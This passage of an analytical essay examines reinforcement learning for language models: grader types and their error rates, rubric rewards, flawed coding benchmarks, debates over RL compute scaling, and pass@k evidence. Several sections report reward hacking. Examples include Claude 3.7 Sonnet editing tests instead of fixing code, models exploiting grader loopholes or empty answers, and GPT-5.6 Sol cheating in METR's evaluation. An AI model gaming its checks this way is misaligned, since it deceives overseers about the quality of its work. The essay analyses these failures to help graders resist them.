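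A rubric for the memo might award credit for a comparison with two competitors, but the language models that apply rubrics tend to be too generous. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, compared several graders with a panel of stronger models on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld credit in 6.8%. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 4.8% and 3.2%.

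A reward model, trained on people's preferences, gives the memo a single score. It needs no new rubric for each task, but nobody can see why a memo scored badly, and the model learns whatever the raters liked. Patel and AJ partly blame RL on user preferences for GPT-4o's sycophancy. A reward model trained on bankers' choices might similarly favour confident prose.

An expert can judge the whole memo, but not at the scale RL needs. If a credit officer takes half an hour per memo and costs $150 an hour, grading 64 rollouts of one task costs $4,800, more than twice the upper end of what it usually costs to build the task. Grading a training step as large as Xiaomi's, with about 25,000 rollouts, would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of one person's work.

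| Grader | Cost per memo | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks | Under $0.001 | Under a second | Rejects correct figures in an unexpected form and ignores the reasoning |
| Rubric scored by a model | $0.02 to $0.10 | Seconds to a minute | Credits points that the memo only partly makes |
| Reward model | Under $0.01 | About a second | Favours a style that raters liked |
| Expert review | About $75 | Hours or days | Overlooks details, and different experts disagree |

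These costs are rough estimates. For the rubric, they assume that the grader reads 20,000 tokens at $1 to $5 per million.

Developers therefore use experts mainly to build and check cheaper graders. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the asset manager Vanguard, proposes a way to do this with about 100 graded examples. The researchers train a model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. Experts score a sample of rewrites from 0 to 2 and explain their scores, and the researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. During training, a language model applies the rubric, and the researchers combine its score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

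The combined reward varied within 44% of groups of eight rollouts, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, so the model could learn from many more groups. The share of searches with an answer in the top three results improved by up to 6%. However, Bansal and colleagues trained a small model on general-knowledge questions, not financial documents. Their automatic measure also gave partial credit, so the improvement may not come mainly from the experts' rubric.

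### Why small errors matter

Suppose the model writes a sound memo in 2% of its attempts. The grader accepts all of those, but also accepts 3% of the bad ones. The share of rewarded memos that are sound is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.03 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.02}{0.0494} \approx 40\%$$

Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 sound memos and about 29 bad ones earn the reward, so about 41% of rewards go to sound memos. If the model's true success rate were 20%, that share would be 89% with the same grader. Small grading error rates therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, which are the ones developers most want to train on.

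They also make it harder to tell which tasks are worth using. The developer would measure a pass rate of 4.9% on this task. The same grader would produce a pass rate of 3% on an impossible task, which meets the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

A reward that is wrong more often than right can still improve a model if the errors are random. The average reward in the example is 0.049. A sound memo earns 1, which is 0.95 above the average, while a bad memo earns 0.03 on average, slightly below it. Training therefore still makes sound memos more likely. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe graders by two error rates, the share of wrong answers they accept and the share of correct answers they reject. If we call these *a* and *b*, the difference between the average rewards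 for right and wrong answers is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

In the example, *J* is 0.97, so random errors weaken the signal by only 3%. At *J* = 0 the reward contains no information, and below zero it trains the model towards wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes *J* 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size, however, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

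A grader's errors are much more dangerous when they depend on something the model can control. Suppose the grader accepts every memo with a certain kind of reassuring summary, and the only bad memos it accepts are those with such a summary. Those bad memos earn the same reward as sound ones and are at first about one and a half times as common as sound ones. The summary is much easier to write than a sound analysis. As training makes the summary more common, the share of bad memos that the grader accepts rises from 3% towards 100%.

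In an arithmetic experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers deliberately trained a model with a flawed grader that accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model learned to exploit the flaw, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct grader. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

Cai and colleagues propose correcting the update for the grader's error rates. One of their corrections needs only the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, which they estimate during training by checking some rejected answers again. Gupta and Joshi report that such corrections have added about 1 to 7 points with real graders, but nobody has tested them on errors that a model can learn to exploit.

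### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is much older than language models. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes changed a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Neither behaviour requires an intent to deceive, since RL reinforces whatever scores well. Engineers often discover a loophole only after the model has used it, which helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees were so concerned about hacking.

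RL can reinforce a hack only if the model sometimes produces it, so chance matters. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten otherwise similar runs with a language-model grader collapsed, mostly because the model found that empty answers could earn rewards. More capable models are likely to find more loopholes, and their mistakes can be harder to recognise. One grader had no reference answers, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

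Distillation can pass on hacking too. In another experiment in the survey, researchers first trained six models on a set of examples in which only 1.2% contained hacking. During later RL, two models began to hack within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed, while the other four hacked little or not at all. A developer that trains a specialist for each domain and distils them all into one model would therefore have to check every specialist's examples.

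Repairing the environment often reduces reward hacking. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic improved its environments, clarified its rewards and monitored training, and Patel and AJ report that hacking fell significantly. In tests of tool-using agents, stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task success rate. In one study, retraining a language-model grader on known tricks prevented all eight collapses those tricks had caused, but a fresh search still found new tricks.

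Using a perfect grader occasionally helps less than one might hope. In the arithmetic experiments, where a faulty grader alone would have stopped progress, using a perfect one on every tenth step let the model learn, but with a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Experts could not grade half the steps of a large training run, so they can't simply make up for a cheap grader with a serious loophole.

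This evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics. They found no training studies of grader errors in long agent tasks, where a model has many more ways to influence its score.

### Faulty tests in coding

Software tests are among the most trusted graders because they run the program. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

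In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that weren't in the prompt. One set of tests required a function to have the name the original programmer chose, so a correct repair with another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests also checked for features that weren't requested in the prompt. The audit covered problems that were hard for o3, so the share of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower than the audit's 59.4%, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the 500.

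OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which mentioned an option that the tests required but the prompt omitted. In training, such a task would reward the model for remembering the original solution.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of the whole set, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI has withdrawn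 its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks accept incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the review with AI agents found it in only 4.1%. Such errors are easy to miss because people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass. The best models had reached 80.3% on the set. If 30% of its tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones, so one that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

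These sets are for testing models, not training them. But developers make many training tasks the same way, from changes to public software, and seldom examine each one as closely. If six engineers each spent an hour on every task, reviewing 300,000 tasks would take 1.8 million hours.

Disputes about scoring can also make it impossible to measure how capable a frontier model is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated, according to R&D World. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates based on the same test:

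| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a much bigger difference than most changes in training would make. If a developer's graders accepted similar cheating during training, the training would reinforce it, though the test doesn't show where GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat.

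### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

A reward model scores answers without comparing them with a reference, which might make it a poor choice for teaching mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* tested this by varying the training prompts and the reward independently. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests, of which only 4.4% concerned mathematics.

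For the first two kinds of prompt, the reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response. Chat requests have no reference answers, so their reward came only from the reward model. Scores in the table are percentages. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests and measure how often another language model prefers the trained model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model.

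| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (coding) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
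| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Models trained on chat requests scored nearly as well on MATH500 as those trained on mathematics, and 2.6 points lower on the harder AIME problems. On open-ended requests, the models trained with answer checks did much worse than the chat-trained ones. More data of the same kind didn't help, since a similar model from another group, trained with answer checks on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

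The researchers suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. Qwen probably also had much of the mathematical ability already, since its MATH500 score reached 76.4% with only 1,000 chat prompts. Better formatting explains little of the gain, because reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% while formatting errors never exceeded 2%. The study had no control run with random rewards. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised an earlier Qwen model's score on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

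The results give only limited support to Amodei's claim that skills carry over from checkable work to other work. Training on mathematics with answer checks raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval 2 score by about 26 points, but that model hadn't yet learned to hold a conversation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had, and the same training raised its score only from 20.8% to 23.3%. Training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1%. Llama's gains in mathematics were small with every method, so the near-match on MATH500 is also less informative for that model.

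With a second language-model judge, the ranking on AlpacaEval 2 stayed the same, but the advantage of chat training over mathematical training fell from 31 points to 13. No people judged the answers, so some of the remaining advantage may reflect preferences that the judges share with the reward model. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, answered without extended reasoning and did not work as agents. Developers can still combine the two kinds of training. Training on mathematics with answer checks, then on chat with the reward model, produced the highest MATH500 score of the 4B runs, 83.2%, and a score of 80.3% on Arena-Hard.

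### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Developers already use rubrics to train commercial models. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI had another model score answers from o1 and its successors against a rubric, and used the scores to train those models to judge more accurately which requests to refuse.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in medicine and science, with a separate rubric for each question. The paper compared it with asking a language model for a single overall score. The best version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI grades with rubrics written by more than 260 physicians. This relative gain would take a score of 30% to about 39%. On GPQA-Diamond, where science questions have a known answer, the gain was 7%. HealthBench suits a model trained on rubrics, so the smaller gain is better evidence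 of improved knowledge or reasoning.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether gains in rubric scores are real. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had newly started to credit. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% by the end. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger grader, the panel rejected 15 to 21% of new medical credit, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score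 was still rising at the end.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted points only vaguely related to the criterion. A credit memo could benefit from all three mistakes by mentioning the right topics without being precise about them.

The rubrics also had a more basic problem that a better grader didn't fix. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts, but it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

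Mahmoud and colleagues score an answer by adding up the weights of the desirable features it has and the undesirable ones it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. The balance between these weights can change which memo training favours. Suppose analysing the loan agreement is worth 5 points, discussing the lost customer 4, and avoiding invented figures 1. A memo that covers both subjects but includes an invented figure scores 9/10, or 0.9. One that omits the customer and has no invented figures scores (5 + 1)/10, or 0.6. If avoiding invented figures were worth 9 points, the scores would be 9/18 = 0.5 and 14/18 = 0.78, and training would favour the second memo.

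Larger penalties can solve only part of this problem because it is difficult to list every way a memo can go wrong. Developers also need to have people or other graders compare whole answers without the rubric during training, and to revise the criteria when those comparisons disagree with the rubric. Reference answers help with writing the initial criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rubrics written with reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

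The evidence from human experts is indirect, because they judged individual criteria and did not compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts on these criteria with those of medical and science experts. Agreement was 79 to 81 out of 100 (macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria), about as high as experts' agreement with one another on similar tests. The panel members may also share blind spots. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the votes of nine frontier models carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

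### When outcomes take months

The real test of the credit memo is whether the company repays its loan, which may take five years to find out. RL needs feedback much sooner because each step builds on the one before. If each step took six months, 1,000 steps would take 500 years. Patel and AJ point out that even tasks lasting a few hours slow training down.

Outcomes are also noisy. Suppose lending decisions based on sound memos turn out well 60% of the time, and those based on poor memos 50%. In the formula for grader errors, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, so *J* is only 0.1. By ordinary statistical standards, the bank would need nearly 400 loans for each kind of memo to tell sound from poor reliably. It also can't compare 64 memos about the same loan by making that loan 64 times.

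Developers can avoid the wait by using old loans, but the model may have read in pre-training which companies later failed. Loans that ended after the pre-training data was collected would be safer, though there are fewer of them. The records also don't show what would have happened if the bank had decided differently, such as whether a company it turned down would have repaid. Doctors' and managers' records have the same gap, since they show only the results of the treatment or plan that someone chose.

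A simulation can supply the missing outcomes where people understand the rules well enough. For example, it can calculate how a rise in interest rates affects loan payments. But its builders must assume how customers and competitors would react, and the AI model will learn to do well under those assumptions. Sutton's objection to simulated worlds is particularly strong here.

The developer can reward earlier results instead of the final one. It could reward the model for a memo if the credit committee finds no mistakes in it within a week, or if the memo's sales forecast is close to the actual figure three months later. The forecast is harder to game because the memo can't change the company's sales, whereas a reward for passing the committee might teach the model to leave out awkward facts.

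In most such domains, developers will have to rely heavily on rubrics and preferences from experts. How well this works depends partly on how much the experts have learned from outcomes. An experienced credit officer has seen many loans succeed or fail and can base the rubric's criteria on those results. Someone who judges ten-year research programmes has seen far fewer reach a result, so there is less reason to expect a high score on their rubric to predict a good outcome.

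## What additional reinforcement learning compute buys

Once a developer has tasks and graders, it must decide how much compute to use on them. On the log-linear curves that Amodei describes, each further gain of the same size requires a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks that developers will soon be unable to afford those increases. He bases this on how little information a rollout provides and on OpenAI's charts.

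### How much information a rollout provides

The first argument comes from Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, the model predicts the next token and then receives the correct one. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so this is the most information a token can provide. Tokens provide less information as the model gets better at predicting them, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

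A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole rollout. If the pass rate is *p*, the average information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The reward provides 1 bit per rollout at a pass rate of 50%, but only about 0.14 bits at 2%, because nearly every rollout fails and another failure adds little information. If a rollout takes 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers typical of the first reasoning models, the reward provides 0.0001 bits per token at a 50% pass rate and 0.000014 at 2%. Pre-training provides 3 bits per token, which is about 30,000 times as much as the reward provides at a 50% pass rate and 210,000 times as much as it provides at 2%. Agents that work on long tasks may use a million tokens per rollout, which makes the gap a hundred times larger.

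Ord adds that these numbers are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and it may learn less. One bit about whether the model completed its task may also be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web comment. Finer rewards provide slightly more information. A rubric with five equally weighted criteria has six possible scores, so it can provide at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Xiaomi's distillation method, in which a teacher scores every token, provides far more, but it requires a teacher that already has the skill.

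Ord suggests that RL has nevertheless worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects models to show fewer unplanned abilities as RL takes up more of their training. If so, a developer would have to train a model in each field separately to give it broad abilities. The agents that trained in a single small environment fit this prediction, but the gains on science questions after RL on mathematics fit it less well. Ord's explanation is a hypothesis, and no experiment has yet linked the number of bits to the amount of transfer.

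### The estimate from OpenAI's charts

The second argument comes from *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay by Ord. When OpenAI announced o1, it published one chart of AIME scores against RL compute and another against inference compute, which the model uses while it answers. Each chart covered roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

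A later chart for o3 showed the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A 60-point rise would take about a 4,300-fold increase based on the o1 chart and 7,400-fold based on the o3 chart, so Ord's figure of 10,000 is on the high side. Nobody can read such charts precisely, though, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from o1's compute axes.

To compare RL with pre-training, Ord uses earlier estimates that inference has to grow about 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, a step of that size would need

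$$100\times \text{ pre-training} \approx 1{,}000\times \text{ inference} \approx 1{,}000{,}000\times \text{ RL}$$

Such poor returns mattered little while RL was a tiny part of training costs. Few developers disclose their RL budgets, but three public figures show how quickly RL's share has grown. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero. DeepSeek later disclosed that its post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, and a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pre-training. The last column of the table shows how much total training compute would rise if the developer increased this spending tenfold and left pre-training unchanged.

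| Model | RL compute as a share of pre-training | Increase in total training compute from ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% (all post-training) | At least 82% |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | 450% |

Ord calculates that increasing RL compute a million-fold from Grok 4's level would require five years of the world's electricity and, for every GPU in xAI's existing data centre, five new data centres of the same size. He concludes that RL can't deliver another improvement as large as the one between GPT generations, although he thinks another tenfold increase in compute might still noticeably improve reasoning.

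### Replies to Ord

The low information content of rewards doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope. Suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for the same result. If a score rises with pre-training compute *C* as *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*, then with RL it would be

$$a + b\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10{,}000}\right) = a + b\log_{10} C - 4b$$

This line is lower but just as steep. A reader pointed this out to Ord and added that the slope becomes shallower only if RL gets less efficient as training continues.

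Ord accepted the correction and suggested why efficiency might fall. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Total compute grew with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times more compute allowed only ten times as many steps. That could make the slope half as steep as for pre-training, but Ord's million-fold estimate requires it to be a third as steep. The reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training. A GPT-sized step would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, which is still very expensive but far less than a million times more.

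The reader also thought more tasks would help. While RL was cheap, developers could add compute more easily than they could build environments, so their models may have overfitted to the tasks they had. As compute becomes the larger expense, spending on new tasks becomes more worthwhile. If this is right, the slopes in OpenAI's charts partly reflect a shortage of good training tasks.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs well. But it calls the data on RL scaling limited, since his estimate depends on a few points and unlabelled axes. It adds that how steeply performance rises with compute depends on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, which were much smaller in scale than o1 or o3, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Better and more varied tasks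 have probably made RL more efficient since o3, and laboratories have put much of their effort into new fields instead of pushing mathematics and code as far as possible.

Epoch AI also disputes that inference costs will stay high. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. After allowing for token prices, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by five to ten times a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on tests than in real use. Cheaper inference also does not reduce the cost of the next increase in RL training.

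Models may be able to use long outputs without training on equally long ones. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. A developer could then train on shorter rollouts, which provide more information per token, and still sell a model that works on tasks for much longer. Tillman describes this ability as recent and thinks laboratories are still learning to produce it.

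Ord had moderated his conclusion by February 2026, when he answered questions in an online forum, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He expected compute scaling to contribute about half as much to AI progress as before, but still to be important. He thought RL compute could grow tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and that developers could afford another tenfold increase after that. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027, so the main part of his forecast can't yet be tested against progress in 2026. He also noted that RL mainly improves skills that have verifiable rewards and that companies care about, so benchmark scores now overstate general progress more than they used to.

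### Curves that level off

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so even a straight line on OpenAI's charts has to bend eventually. Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying where it bends. They describe the pass rate *R* after an amount of compute *C* with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model has a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a *C*mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and a *B* of 1. It scores 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56.4% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16.4 points and the second adds 3.2.

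A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted progress over the next 50,000. However, progress was measured on 1,000 mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, and the extra compute went into repeating the same training set. The curve therefore describes how much a model can gain from a fixed set of tasks.

Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Better loss functions, larger batches, and a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 also helped, as did dropping problems once the model passed them at least 90% of the time. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Many of the technical changes have overlapping effects, since removing just one from the finished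 method usually made training less efficient but barely changed the ceiling.

Better pre-training also improves the results of RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, among models given the same amount of RL, those with lower pre-training loss, which predicted text better, scored higher. The correlations between loss and score were −0.93 to −0.99, and the relationship was strongest at the largest RL budgets. These results suggest that a developer will get more from RL if it also improves the pre-trained model, whereas Ord's comparison treats RL and pre-training as alternatives.

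The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so a developer whose results fall there can't easily tell whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B-Base. (They are not the group that trained Qwen models on six reasoning domains.) A straight line on a logarithmic axis and an S-shaped curve both fitted the first 200 steps of training almost perfectly. When they trained for 150 more steps, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run that also included coding problems began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Meta's report of log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model, like Amodei's claim, is therefore compatible with a later ceiling.

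### New abilities or more reliable ones

A higher score may mean that a model can solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 6%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is nearly 100%. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

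In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RL did better than their base models on a single attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

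Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was just guessing by reading its correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning. They concluded that RL makes a model choose good reasoning paths more often but adds no new ones. Distillation from a stronger model did add new ones.

Longer training seemed to give a different result. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model. In 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that after RL on mathematics, Qwen's pass@1 on a planning task called BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME, the same model's pass@1 rose but its pass@1024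 fell.

They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 attempts per question. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, averaging 2.66 compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Such a strategy isn't necessarily new. If the base model used it in 4% of attempts, a sample of 16 would miss it about half the time.

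*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training continued, it lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Its pass@256 on the whole set could therefore fall even while it was learning to solve new problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems the base model rarely solves. On these problems, training may reinforce a wrong approach before the model happens to produce the right one. Larger groups of rollouts should reduce this risk.

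Greater reliability at each step can also let a model complete long tasks that it used to fail almost every time. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result. A model that completes each step correctly 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes previously unsolvable problems solvable in this way, by improving skills that the model already had. This matters especially for office agents, whose tasks often require many easy actions in sequence. Such improvement need not involve deeper changes in how a model reasons. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL improved performance by changing which outputs a model chose, while its internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same.

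The studies can be reconciled if RL usually makes a model's existing strategies more reliable, sometimes lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before, and sometimes leaves it unable to solve problems it once could. How much the losses matter depends on the work. A programmer with a good test suite can generate 1,000 solutions and keep one that passes. Nobody will read 1,000 credit memos to find the sound one, so a higher pass@1 is worth having there even if pass@1024 falls.

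### Whether new domains restart the gains

If scores on one set of tasks have a ceiling, a developer can train on another set. On the illustrative curve above, 100,000 GPU-hours of training on a single field raise its score from 20% to 59.6%. The same amount of compute divided equally among ten similar fields raises each of them to 56.4%, for a total gain of 364 points instead of about 40. That total assumes the fields don't help one another, but interference between them could reduce it. Ord's estimates describe progress on one kind of test, so they may greatly understate what a developer gains by using additional compute on fields where it has done little training.

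Adding fields would be more useful if it also raised the limit on performance in the old ones, but this requires transfer. A mathematical model by Cheng, Huang and colleagues offers a possible mechanism. In it, RL strengthens the strategies that worked on training tasks, making them more likely to be used on similar new tasks. Performance on a new task improves if one of those strategies suits it, but falls if they crowd out the only strategy that works. Training on a wider range of tasks might therefore keep more strategies in use. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, the change in Qwen's pass@1024 on programming contests reversed direction. But that run also levelled off sooner, even on mathematics, so including a second domain from the start didn't postpone the plateau.

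*RLVE* comes closest to showing that fresh tasks can restart progress. In its experiment, a heavily trained model gained far more from 400 new puzzle environments than from further training on its old tasks. This is good evidence that a model can plateau on one set of tasks and still have much to learn from another. It doesn't show that the new tasks had to come from new domains, because additional unfamiliar problems in the original domains might have worked too.

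A developer can also get past a plateau without adding new tasks. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a later ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With 16 rollouts per prompt, further training soon stagnated, and the mathematics score peaked at 62.08. With 512 rollouts per prompt, the score kept rising and reached 63.03, and the model also improved at code and logic puzzles. Larger groups can include rare successes that 16 rollouts would miss. The gain of about a point in mathematics is small, but it shows that a model can plateau while it still has more to learn from its existing tasks.

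There is still little evidence on how reinforcement learning scales across several domains. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and found that performance in each domain followed its own predictable curve. A developer could use such curves to move compute away from a domain as performance approaches its ceiling. With hundreds of domains, the developer would need to estimate hundreds of ceilings. For work graded by rubric, a rising curve might mean that the model is getting better at the work or at exploiting the grader.

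## What the progress of frontier models since 2025 shows

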